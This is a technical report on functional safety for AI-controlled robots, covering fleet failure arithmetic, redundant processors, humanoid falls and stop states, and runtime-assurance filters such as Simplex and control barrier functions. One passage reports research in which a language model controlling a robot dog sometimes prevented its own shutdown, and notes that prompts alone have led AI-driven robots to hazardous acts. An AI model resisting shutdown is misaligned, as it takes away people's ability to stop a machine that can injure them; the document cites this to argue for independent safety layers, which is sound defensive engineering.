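Giving each part equal weight in the average causes a smaller error. Coverage is a share of the failure rate, so parts that fail more often should count for more. If 80% of channel B's dangerous failures arose in its logic, its coverage would be 84% instead of 93%. The design could still reach PL d if it met the other conditions.

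The tests provide little evidence about the percentages, because most of the injected faults only set the flag that a self-test would set on finding an error. These faults showed that the channel stops once the flag is set, which is useful, but not how many real errors the self-test would find. Unplugging one channel's input was more realistic, and the other channel detected the mismatch each time.

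### What PL d means for a fleet

A fleet of 10,000 robots that each run for 5,000 hours a year accumulates 50 million hours. At PL d, each safety function would fail dangerously 5 to 50 times a year across the fleet. For a single robot, the chance of such a failure in a year is between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. If every robot relies on four such functions, the fleet would have 20 to 200 dangerous failures a year.

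These failures lead to injury only in combination with other events. A robot with a failed speed limiter can hurt someone only if the policy commands an excessive speed while a person is within reach. Even then, the person may step back or another device may stop the arm.

How many injuries result from failed speed limiters depends heavily on how often the policy commands a dangerous speed, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 50 limiters in a fleet fail in a year and staff test each one every 500 operating hours, so a failure goes unnoticed for 250 hours on average. Suppose also that the policy commands a dangerous speed near a person once every 1,000 hours, and that one in ten of these commands injures someone if the limiter has failed. The fleet would then have about one injury a year from this cause. If the policy made the same mistake every 10 hours, about 40 of the 50 failures would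 injure someone before the next test.

The inputs are invented, but the comparison holds generally. A governor that has to correct a learned policy several times a shift needs to be far more reliable, or tested far more often, than one that acts once a year. The ordinary, lower limit described in the previous section also helps.

The hourly rates cover random hardware failures, which affect one robot at a time. A programming error in the limiter, by contrast, is present in all 10,000 robots from the day of the update and may show up in all of them under the same conditions. The grade also doesn't indicate whether the limit is right. A PL e function that reliably holds the arm to 1 m/s will still allow that speed when a hand is trapped under the tool and the limit should be 0.16 m/s.

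### Two processors for a camera-based safety system

Cheap chips that can run a camera model were not designed for safety functions. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to compensate by using two. Each Rockchip RK3588 checks camera images for people and independently determines whether the robot may run at full speed, must slow down or must stop. Each has its own memory, storage, watchdog and power domain. The two chips exchange heartbeats, and each measures the other's supply voltage, which can reveal a voltage drop while the software still appears to work.

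The team timed 10,000 cycles in three scenes, including one with a partly hidden worker and one with several people. The time from image to decision averaged 35 to 40 ms. The team calls the slowest cycle, at 58 ms, the worst case, but slower cycles may occur that the test did not capture. Run one after another, 10,000 cycles take about six minutes, which is far too short to test against the PL d limit of at most one dangerous failure in a million hours.

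They also injected four faults.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Lost heartbeat | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Frozen AI accelerator | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Sensor fault | 2.01 s | 1.2 s |

The two long recovery times are for reboots, during which the other chip works alone. The paper argues that the design therefore still satisfies Category 3. An unrelated second failure within 40 seconds is very unlikely, at about 1 in 80 million for a channel that fails on average once in 100 years. But if a voltage drop has just crashed one chip, its cause could well affect the other too. Stopping the robot until both chips are back would be safer, though some work would be lost.

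The paper argues that there is a path to Category 3 and PL d, but it gives no mean time to dangerous failure, diagnostic coverage percentage or common-cause score, and it says that it does not claim full certification. It also doesn't report how often the system fails to detect a person. Using two chips protects against broken hardware, but they have the same design and appear to run the same software, so both may overlook the same person.

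The stopping rule has a problem of its own. During design, a large language model helped the team turn the text of ISO 13849-1 into a formula, which engineers are then meant to verify. It requires a distance of at least

v_max × T_stop + 1.5 × braking distance

where v_max is the highest relative speed of robot and person and T_stop is the time from image to decision. For the bench arm and a person walking at 1.6 m/s, this gives 2.6 × 0.058 + 0.15 = 0.30 m. The formula in the previous section gives 0.57 m with the same delay, before any allowance for reach or sensor error. The difference arises because the person keeps walking while the arm brakes, and covers 32 cm in those 0.2 s. The extra half of the braking distance makes up for only 5 cm of that. Two perfectly reliable processors would apply this rule and still let the arm hit someone.

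### Keeping the AI out of the stop path

Palisade Research reported in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (February 2026) that a language model controlling a robot dog sometimes prevented the robot's shutdown. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that prompts alone have led AI-driven robots to hazardous acts. A safety layer must therefore work even if the model sends the worst commands it can.

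A simple way to achieve this is to let the safety controller decide whether the motors get power, using a rule such as

motion allowed = button not pressed AND heartbeat on time AND speed within limit AND reset done

The computer running the policy sends the heartbeat and may request a stop at any time. Nothing it transmits should be able to bypass the emergency stop button, raise the speed limit or count as a reset, and it must not be able to cancel a stop.

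The rule has to run where the policy cannot interfere with it. If safety functions share hardware with other software, ISO 13849-1 requires the designer to show that the other software cannot block or delay them, even when something fails. This is hard to show when the other software is a large model that fills the memory, heats the chip and takes a different amount of time to process each image. Giving the safety functions their own processor, memory and power supply leaves the designer far fewer interactions to rule out. The watchdog needs the same separation, but Wen and Tan run channel B's watchdog in software on the processor it supervises.

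Ding and colleagues show how one shared computer can prevent a whole safety function from being rated. They put a safety-rated light curtain, emergency stop and controller around a Unitree G1 humanoid and sent the stop signal over a safety-rated radio protocol. But on the robot, a program on the ordinary onboard computer receives the signal and passes it to the balancing policy, which runs on the same computer. The dangerous failure rate of that last step is unknown, so the team gives no figure for the complete function. They also fitted an obstacle stop based on a laser scanner, but left it out of the safety calculation because its reliability and independence had not been established. More research teams should leave out their own software limits when the reliability or independence of those limits has not been established.

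Only people should be able to reset a stop. In Wen and Tan's design, the reset responds only to the moment someone presses the button, so a button that is stuck or taped down cannot keep clearing faults. The button should have its own wire to the safety controller. If the reset is a message on the robot's network, any program with access to that network can send it, including an AI agent with tools for fixing errors.

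Settings and updates need similar protection. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw that could give attackers complete control of several Unitree models. If an intruder raises the bench arm's speed limit from 1 to 3 m/s, the limiter still works and passes its self-tests, but it enforces the wrong limit. The checksums that the 2025 robot standards require can reveal such a change but can't prevent it.

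The safety controller should store its own limits and accept new ones only while the robot is stationary and someone turns a key on the machine. It should also reject software without a valid digital signature from the manufacturer. A signature proves where an update came from, but the update may still contain a mistake, so staff need to test the limits and stops after each update. Installing updates on a few robots first keeps one mistake from disabling protection across the fleet.

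Functional safety standards and guidance have begun to cover security, remote access and the setting of parameters by software. According to ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, the revised European version of IEC 62061 defines software-based parameter setting more clearly and adds coverage of security. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), the German accident insurers' guide to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1, has sections on both remote access and software-based settings.

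### What still connects the layers

Separate computers can still fail together. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, traces how faults and attacks spread between a robot's physical parts, system software, decision-making and cloud services. On a robot arm, the most common connections between computers are shared sensors and a shared power supply.

If the joint controller and the speed monitor read the same position sensor, a slipping sensor coupling can cause errors in both. If the sensor registers only half of the joint's movement, the controller will drive the arm at 2 m/s when the target is 1 m/s, and the monitor will also measure 1 m/s. A second sensor on the other side of the gearbox would reveal the difference. Similarly, if the policy and the person detector use the same camera, grease on its lens can hide a person from both. The grease would not affect a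 laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive mat.

A total loss of power is relatively harmless for the bench arm, because the brakes close. A partial loss is worse, because the voltage may fall far enough to cause wrong calculations without shutting the processors down. On a mobile robot, the motors, the policy's computer and the safety controller often share a battery, so a sudden acceleration can lower the voltage for all of them. The safety controller therefore needs its own voltage regulator and a monitor that cuts the torque as soon as the supply voltage leaves its permitted range.

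All the stop paths also use the same brakes. If oil on the brake discs halves the bench arm's deceleration to 2.5 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 20 cm, whether a watchdog, a scanner or a person triggered the stop. Redundant electronics don't change this, so maintenance staff have to measure the stopping distance regularly.

A robot with arms can also physically interfere with its own safeguards. If it accidentally presses the emergency stop, it only stops. It does more harm if it leans on the reset button, puts a box in front of a scanner or parks a trolley where people need to stand to reach the stop. It can do these things without intent. For example, a policy tidying a room may move a trolley to the nearest free wall and block access to the stop.

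If a fixed bench arm and its tool can reach 1 m from the base, the reset button should be further away than that, with a margin for any long object the gripper might hold. Distance offers no protection with a mobile robot, because it can go wherever people go, but the reset can require a key that a supervisor carries. The stop button can be placed high on the robot's back, out of reach of its own hands, so that it stays available wherever the robot goes. A handset lets people stop the robot when they cannot safely get close enough to press the button.

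## What if stopping the robot is itself dangerous?

Every stop described so far leaves the arm still, with no power in its motors. This is usually safe for the bench arm because bolts hold its base in place and springs close its brakes, so gravity cannot move it. But if the arm has pinned a hand to the bench, the hand stays trapped until someone releases the brakes.

A dynamically stable robot falls unless it actively balances, so it has no safe stopped state while standing. Safe torque off lets its legs fold. Brakes don't solve the problem either. According to *AI-SafeHumanRobot*, a project at the German university RPTU, a humanoid whose joints suddenly lock becomes a "standing pendulum" and falls over.

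Digit 5, the warehouse humanoid that Agility Robotics unveiled in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and is 1.81 m tall, according to techAU. Assuming its centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, a fall can release up to 129 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 1,100 joules. Stopping the bench arm removes all of the 5 joules it carries at 1 m/s, but Digit keeps its 1,100 joules for as long as it stands, so a speed limit does little to reduce its largest hazard.

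Modelling the robot as a stiff, uniform rod, 1.81 m long and pivoting at its feet, gives an estimate of how quickly such a fall happens. The head would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.81) ≈ 7.3 m/s. From a lean of 5°, the fall would take about 1.3 s, but after the first half-second the lean would be only 11°, which a bystander could easily miss. A bystander who reacts in 0.53 s, the average in the Japanese teaching experiment, and walks straight back at 1.6 m/s would move 1.2 m before the robot lands, so anyone who started within 60 cm of its feet would still be under it.

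### How Agility changed the way Digit stops

Agility Robotics says it learned what factories require from early industrial customers, including Amazon in 2023. The third-generation Digit still had only the remote emergency stop mentioned earlier. With the external safety controller that followed, the robot fell when the connection failed.

That failure contradicts a basic rule of machine safety, that stopping a machine makes it safe. The bench arm stops when it misses its heartbeat, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes of work. If a humanoid loses power whenever its radio link drops out, each false alarm causes a fall.

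Agility then moved the safety controller onto the robot and added a category 1 stop. The Robot Report's *Agility Robotics shows off latest advances for Digit humanoid* (2025) describes an emergency stop button, a safety fieldbus and a controller whose safety functions meet PL d. When someone presses the button, power stays on until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot makes the same controlled stop if it loses its connection.

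A category 1 stop still ends with a power cut, so the robot has to reach a pose it can hold without motors. Whether it can depends partly on the shape of its legs. Earlier Digits had legs that bent backwards like a bird's. Digit 5's knees bend more like a person's, which lets it kneel on pads without knocking its ankles on the floor, and it can sit with its motors off, according to Infobae's *Así es el robot que se carga en 9 minutos para trabajar* (2026). Once seated, it has a safe state much like the bench arm's.

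Digit 5 is also designed to avoid needing an emergency stop. It uses AI to detect people and responds according to how close they are. TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* reports that it steps aside or stands still for someone at a distance, and may sit down if they come very close. A separate safety controller triggers these responses, and lights and sounds announce the robot's movements.

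Sitting takes time, however. If it takes 2 s, a person walking towards the robot covers 3.2 m before it is seated. To keep that person beyond the 1.8 m reach of a full-length fall, the robot would have to start sitting when they were 3.2 + 1.8 = 5 m away. In a busy aisle, it would be seated for much of the day. If it waits until someone is very close, it sits down within falling distance of them, which is safe only if its legs and balance control work.

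The emergency stop button is on Digit 5's back, so whoever presses it is also within that distance. A handheld stop pendant lets someone stop the robot from farther away. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a partnership with FORT Robotics, which supplies such a pendant and a system that gives the robot information from beyond the range of its own sensors. For example, a camera above a blind corner could give Digit the extra seconds it needs to sit.

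### Company claims and independent certificates

Agility uses the term "cooperative safety" to describe a robot sharing a space with people at a safe distance, without barriers. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview about the company's robots, Agility said this was a hard problem and claimed "we have solved it".

Agility Robotics has been more careful in its later announcements. In October 2026, it said that NVIDIA's inspection laboratory would help evaluate Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity "ahead of final third-party certification". NVIDIA also supplies Digit 5's computers and parts of its safety system, so its laboratory is not fully independent. Early access is due in the first half of 2027. Agility expects Digit 5 to carry the CE mark, which for most machines is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product complies with European law.

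Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that, according to Agility, the previous model, Digit 4, passed an independent evaluation against the standards of OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, on a customer's production line. But Digit 4 works behind barriers, which remove the risk that Digit 5 would have to control by itself. Agility's business chief told Claims Journal (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026) that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. That is a good commercial reason to remove the walls, but it doesn't show that the robot is safe without them.

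Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that SGS Fimko, a Finnish testing company, had certified its fenceless MR-1 robot arm to ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1, with all its safety features at PL d. A buyer can check these details. But the arm stands on a fixed base, so the certifier did not have to consider the danger of it losing its balance.

News from autumn 2026 has not closed this gap. Agility Robotics (2026) announced on 26 October that two more warehouses run by the logistics company GXO would start with Digit 4 in early 2027 and switch to Digit 5 once it is available. On 11 November, *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) still described Digit 5 as under development for shared spaces.

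### Other ways to deal with a fall

Neura Robotics, a German company, plans for its 80 kg humanoid to collapse in place. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to regain its balance, and if that fails, it folds onto itself "like an imploding building", according to founder David Reger in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Reger gave no test results. Folding keeps the impact close to the robot's feet, so a person a metre away may escape a blow that a rigid fall would have delivered. The collapse still releases about 700 joules if the centre of mass is again at 0.9 m.

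Researchers have also developed controllers that predict a fall and change how the robot lands. Yun, Goswami and Sakagami (2009), in *Safe Fall*, simulated a humanoid that turns its fall away from a person. A toppling robot tips over an edge of the area between its feet, so it can change the direction of its fall by taking a quick step that reshapes that area. *SafeFall* (2025), a separate project, trained one neural network to recognise unavoidable falls and another to control the landing. On a Unitree G1 humanoid, it cut peak contact forces by 68% compared with unprotected falls and prevented 99% of impacts on fragile parts.

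Those results concern damage to the robot, and a landing that protects its head and hands may still put its full weight on someone's leg. The forces would also be much larger with Digit, which is heavier than the roughly 35 kg G1. The predictor is hard to tune as well. Reacting to every stumble would throw the robot down when an extra step would have saved it, but waiting for certainty would use up much of the 1.3 s available to act.

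A wheeled base avoids most of these problems. Dexmate, an American company, puts the battery and electronics in the base of its two-armed robot, and its co-founder promises that "it will not fall". That is true when the robot is at rest on level ground, but a braking robot tips forward if its deceleration exceeds g × b/h, where g is 9.81 m/s², b is the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the front wheels and h is the height of the centre of mass. With b = 0.3 m and h = 0.5 m, the robot can brake at up to 5.9 m/s². If it lifts a heavy box and raises the centre of mass to 1 m, the limit falls to 2.9 m/s², and braking as hard as the bench arm does would tip it over. Such a robot needs a governor that lowers its speed when it carries a load high up, but it can cut its power safely once it has stopped.

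People can also stay clear of a falling robot. The *POSITRON Whitepaper* from Synapticon, a German maker of motor drives, proposes adding a fall zone, S_f, the area that a falling humanoid sweeps, to the formula for the protective distance between person and robot. For a humanoid with the same speed, reaction time and braking as the bench arm, the distance would grow from 0.68 m to about 2.5 m, or 2.9 m if the robot were reaching up to Digit 5's maximum of 2.2 m. These larger distances show how much floor space a standing humanoid needs if people don't trust its balance. The fall zone is a vendor's proposal and not part of a published standard, but the physics behind it is sound.

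### What ISO 25785-1 will cover

No existing robot standard fits a balancing machine in a factory. According to BSI's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes such robots, ISO 10218 does not deal with the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, excludes industrial sites. Sárosi's (2025) review of 121 studies, *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, also found that key standards lag behind the technology.

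ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It applies to any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether it has two legs, four legs or wheels. A second part will cover installing such robots at a workplace. Agility proposed the standard, and the title avoids the word "humanoid", which the company considers vague, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

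The scope covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not include a humanoid in a home or a shop. It also leaves out robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, although a humanoid that a person steers remotely can fall on someone just as an autonomous one can.

The project won approval in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다*. The text is a committee draft at stage 30.20, so committee members are now commenting on it. A wider enquiry and final approval come later, with publication planned for about May 2028. Digit 5 is therefore due on sale before the standard for its most distinctive hazard is finished. Until then, a certifier can assess the robot's electronics against ISO 13849-1 and examine the manufacturer's argument about falls, but has no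 agreed test for how the robot should stop.

### Drones, surgical robots and cars

Engineers of other machines have faced the same problem for longer. A 2 kg drone 50 m up has about 980 joules of potential energy, nearly as much as a standing Digit. If it loses its radio link, it can fly home by satellite navigation. If it loses navigation too, it can land where it is, which requires only a working attitude controller and enough battery. Flight termination, the last resort, stops the motors and may open a parachute. PX4, an open-source autopilot, lets the operator assign such responses to different faults and carries out the most severe response if several faults occur together.

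Ending a drone's flight is worthwhile only because the drone might do more harm by flying on towards a crowd or an airport than by dropping into a field. Its parachute needs a separate battery and trigger because the main battery may be dead when the parachute is needed.

When a surgical robot stops, its instruments may still be inside the patient. Freezing the arms stops a wrong movement, but an instrument may be holding a blood vessel, and the patient's breathing still moves the surrounding tissue. Opening the jaws automatically could make the vessel bleed, and retracting the arms could tear tissue that the computer had not recognised. The usual fallback is therefore to hold still while the surgical team decides what to do. The team can use a mechanical release to remove the instrument by hand, and must be ready to finish the operation without the robot. This works because trained people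 are always at the table, whereas a warehouse robot may have no one nearby at night.

An automated car stays upright when it stops, but it may stop in a dangerous place. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the car asks the driver to take over and, if the driver hasn't responded after 10 s, can brake to a standstill with its hazard lights on. It normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, stopping from 130 km/h takes 9 s and 163 m, and the brakes, steering and road sensing must all keep working until the car stops. A car standing in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

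Pulling over would usually be better than stopping where the car is, but a fallback that suits nearly every fault can still be wrong for a particular one. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her as it pulled over.

### A ranked list of fallback states

Where a machine has no single safe state, its designers have to rank several imperfect ones. For a humanoid, the list might look like this:

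| Fallback | What has to work | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Step aside or stand still | detection of people, balance control, legs, main battery | the robot can still fall |
| Sit down, then cut the torque | balance control and legs for about 2 s, with some power | a fall on the way down; a foot under the robot |
| Fold up with damped joints | a relay that short-circuits the motor windings | a slower collapse within a small area |
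| Cut the power | nothing | an uncontrolled fall |

Damping works because a motor with short-circuited windings acts as a generator and resists being turned. This resistance needs no computer or battery. It grows with speed, so it can slow the robot's collapse but cannot hold the robot up.

Each fallback must still work after the failure that ruled out the one above it. If standing still and sitting down use the same battery, tilt sensor and processor, a fault in any one of them can disable both. Sitting therefore needs its own reserve supply, tilt sensor and small processor. The reserve supply can be small, because even if the motors draw 1,000 W for 2 s, they use only 2,000 joules, or about half a watt-hour. Duplicating the legs is impractical, so the lower fallbacks must work with a failed joint.

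The order also has to depend on the surroundings. Sitting down is a poor choice on a staircase or while holding a 20 kg box overhead, as is standing still in front of a fire exit. Each of these conditions needs a sensor and a rule, and any rule can be wrong. Restricting where the robot goes, for instance by keeping it off stairs, may be better than adding another rule.

### Is a stop that needs balance still simple?

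Critics can object that a controlled sit gives up the main advantage of an emergency stop. Safe torque off works because it depends on so little of the machine, whereas a controlled sit needs motors, sensors and software to work together for two seconds.

The arithmetic supports the objection. Suppose sitting depends on 12 leg joints and each fails dangerously 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, which is within PL d. Even without counting the tilt sensor, the processor or the software, the joints together fail 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour, which is only PL b. If every such failure topples the robot, a fleet of 10,000 robots working 5,000 hours a year would have 180 falls a year from joint failures. A PL d or PL e safety controller, such as the PL e computer that the RPTU project is aiming for, doesn't make the joints more reliable.

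However, a standing robot tests its legs all the time, so a joint failure is usually obvious at once, whereas a fault in a rarely used relay may stay hidden for years. If the legs were working when the stop began, the chance that a joint fails during the next 2 s is about 1 in 500 million at the same rates. A controlled sit is therefore much safer than a power cut when a person walks towards a healthy robot.

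Which of these arguments holds depends on why the robot needs to stop. A person coming close doesn't affect whether the legs work. But a failed knee, a collapsing battery voltage or a crashed balance program is a reason to stop the robot and also prevents a controlled stop. The same problem arises when someone presses the button because the robot is thrashing about, since a controlled stop relies on a controller that may be causing the thrashing.

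The choice between fallbacks can still be simple. A small safety controller could start a timer when the stop begins, check the robot's tilt and height against the planned descent, and switch to damped joints if either leaves its permitted range or the robot isn't seated within 2 s. This logic has few enough states that engineers can test them all. It guarantees that the motors lose drive power on time, but not that the robot lands softly. As long as a single leg fault can bring down a 129 kg robot, people need to stay outside its fall zone or behind a barrier whenever it is standing.

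## How can a simple controller overrule a learned one in time?

The timer and tilt check proposed for a sitting humanoid let a complicated controller work until it leaves a permitted range, then take over. Engineers call this runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and backup controller overrule an untrusted controller during operation. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

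In sorting software, for example, a fast, complicated program sorts a list, and a short check tests whether the result is complete and in order. If it isn't, a slow program with a proof of correctness sorts the list again. The final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty. A robot is harder to protect this way because nobody can undo a movement, so its monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent the harm.

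### The switch and the recoverable set

On the bench arm, the untrusted controller is the VLA. The trusted backup does nothing except brake at 5 m/s². The monitor reads the arm's speed and its distance from the nearest obstacle, and a switching rule decides whose command reaches the motors. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule as a formula, which in words is

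command sent = the policy's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise the backup's command

Here, a state is safe only if the backup can still prevent harm. The recoverable set contains only such states. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall, but no driver could stop it in time. The same is true of the bench arm when it is 5 cm from a forearm and moving at 1 m/s, because it needs 10 cm to brake. A monitor that waits for the tool to enter a forbidden zone therefore acts too late.

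If the arm starts at rest, which is a recoverable state, the switch keeps it recoverable regardless of how the policy works. At each check, the monitor predicts where the policy's command would take the arm by the next check. If that state is recoverable, the monitor lets the command through, since the backup will still be able to stop the arm at the next check. If it isn't, the backup takes over immediately, from a state that the previous check showed to be recoverable.

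Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism does not become harder when the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This is the main attraction for learned policies, since a laboratory could retrain its VLA every week and keep the same braking rule. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. One reason, shown by the earlier fleet calculation, is that a limiter must be far more reliable if the policy makes dangerous mistakes every day.

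The recoverable set depends on the backup. If the bench arm's backup could also lift the tool over an obstacle, the arm could safely go faster at the same distance, but engineers would have to verify that movement too. For a simple backup, they can work out the set in advance and store it as a formula. For a complicated robot, the monitor can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the predicted next state and check that it ends in a state the robot can stay in, such as a standstill. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its manoeuvre might end with it circling at a safe height.

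Simulation errors grow with the length of the predicted manoeuvre, and the computer checks only separate points along it. An arm moving at 1 m/s travels 5 cm between points 50 ms apart, so the check can miss a finger between them. The monitor therefore needs closer points or a margin around each one.

Designers also have to decide when the policy gets control back. If the switch returns it as soon as the arm re-enters the recoverable set, a policy that still commands forward motion will push the arm back to the boundary, and the arm will alternate between driving and braking many times a second. This chatter wears out gears and brakes. A latched switch keeps the backup in charge until a separate condition holds, such as the arm having stood still for a second or a person having released it.

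### The braking-distance rule

For an arm moving straight towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance. With speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the arm can stop in time if

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ d

Solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √((aτ)² + 2ad) − aτ

With a = 5 m/s², τ = 0.1 s and d = 0.5 m, the limit is √(0.25 + 5) − 0.5 ≈ 1.8 m/s. At that speed, the arm covers 18 cm during the delay and 32 cm while braking. The bench arm's normal speed is only 1 m/s, so the rule would not slow it until it came within 20 cm of the obstacle.

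The table shows what happens when a wrong number in the monitor causes it to still permit 1.8 m/s at an estimated distance of 0.5 m.

| True situation | Correct speed limit | Result at 1.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| All numbers correct | 1.8 m/s | stops just at the obstacle |
| Delay is 0.2 s instead of 0.1 s | 1.4 m/s | needs 18 cm too much, hits at 1.3 m/s |
| Obstacle is 0.4 m away instead of 0.5 m | 1.6 m/s | needs 10 cm too much, hits at 1.0 m/s |
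| Arm brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | 1.6 m/s | needs 8 cm too much, hits at 0.8 m/s |

Small errors lead to fast collisions because a braking arm loses more speed per metre as it nears a stop. If the arm needs e metres more than it has, it hits the obstacle at √(2ae), so a shortfall of 1 cm causes an impact at 0.3 m/s. Calculating the speed limit from the worst plausible values allows for these errors. If the distance may be overestimated by 10 cm and the delay may reach 0.2 s, the limit becomes 1.2 m/s.

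The rule also assumes that the arm holds a steady speed during the delay. If the arm accelerates, it needs a lower limit, as with the watchdog's timeout. An acceleration of 5 m/s² reduces the limit at half a metre from 1.8 m/s to 1.3 m/s. A moving person reduces it further, as in the formula for the separation distance.

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch either accepts a whole command or discards it. If the VLA moves the tool slightly too fast past a person's forearm, the robot arm brakes, even though a small correction would have been enough. Another kind of safety filter changes the command only as much as it has to. Most of these filters use a control barrier function.

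The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all, so the robot never crosses.

Suppose the policy commands speeds and the obstacle stands still. The simplest choice for h is the distance d, which shrinks at the approach speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ γd. With γ = 5 per second, the filter starts to slow the bench arm at 20 cm and allows 0.5 m/s at 10 cm and 0.1 m/s at 2 cm. The hardest braking comes at the start, when the filter requires γ × v = 5 m/s², exactly the arm's limit. With γ = 20, the filter would start slowing the arm only at 5 cm and would require 20 m/s². The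 arm could still brake at only 5 m/s², so it would hit the obstacle at 0.7 m/s.

If the policy commands accelerations or torques, distance alone doesn't work as h. An acceleration takes time to change the speed, so at any given instant the command has no effect on how fast the distance shrinks. The designer can include the braking distance instead:

h = d − v²/(2a)

If u is the commanded acceleration towards the obstacle, the condition becomes u ≤ a(γh/v − 1). The next table applies this condition to the bench arm at 1 m/s with γ = 5, ignoring the delay.

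| Distance | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 40 cm | 0.3 m | accelerating at up to 2.5 m/s² |
| 30 cm | 0.2 m | holding the speed |
| 20 cm | 0.1 m | braking at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
| 10 cm | 0 | full braking at 5 m/s² |

Full braking satisfies the condition at every point where h is not negative, so the filter always has at least one command to choose. Finding such an h is the hard part of the method. It takes a line of algebra for a stiff arm with one obstacle, but it can be a research project for a robot with many joints.

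To find the nearest safe command, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It minimises the squared difference between the command it sends and the command the policy asked for, subject to one inequality for each obstacle or limit. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem for which fast and dependable solution methods exist. With speed commands and a single obstacle, the answer fits in one line:

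v_sent = v_policy − max(0, n·v_policy − γd) n

Here n is a vector of length 1 pointing at the obstacle, and n·v_policy is the component of the commanded velocity in that direction. If the policy commands 0.8 m/s towards a forearm 10 cm away and 0.6 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the forearm to 0.5 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the tool slides past instead of stopping.

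Sources disagree on how smoothly barrier filters intervene. Hobbs and colleagues describe their interventions as smooth and associate chatter with switching, whereas *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) lists chatter among the problems of barrier filters. Part of the difference may arise because the equations describe a filter that acts continuously, while a real one acts in steps. In each step of length Δt, the filter lets the bench arm use up a share γΔt of the remaining distance to the obstacle. With γ = 5, that share is 10% at 50 steps a second. At 5 steps a second it is 100%, so the arm can reach the obstacle in a single step. A filter that runs only when a slow VLA delivers a new command is therefore unsafe, and it should run at the rate of the joint controller instead.

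### Other ways to filter a command

Several other methods do the same job with different information and different amounts of computing.

| Method | What it changes | What it needs | Computation while the robot runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | replaces the whole command | a backup controller and its recoverable set | one check, or one simulated manoeuvre |
| Control barrier function | shifts the command to the nearest safe one | a robot model and a suitable h | a small quadratic program |
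| Reference governor | shortens the step to a new target | a model of the robot together with its trusted joint controller | a search for the longest safe step |
| Predictive safety filter | adjusts the first command of a planned sequence | a robot model and a set of safe end states | an optimisation over the whole sequence |
| Reachability method | switches to a stop it has already verified | limits on errors and on how fast objects move | all positions that robot and objects could reach |
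| Shield | blocks certain actions | a finite list of states, actions and their outcomes | a table lookup |

A reference governor suits a robot whose joint controller is trustworthy but whose targets are not. Suppose the VLA sends a target 50 cm away, a shelf stands 42 cm away, and the joint controller overshoots each step by 10%. The governor shortens the step to 38 cm, so the robot reaches only 41.8 cm with the overshoot. The governor doesn't change the joint controller, which helps if that controller is already certified.

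A predictive safety filter plans a short sequence of commands that begins as close as possible to the policy's command and ends in a state the robot can hold. It can find manoeuvres that a barrier filter would miss, such as slowing down early to get round a corner. However, it has to solve a larger optimisation in every cycle, and if the optimisation does not finish on time, the robot has to continue with the last complete plan.

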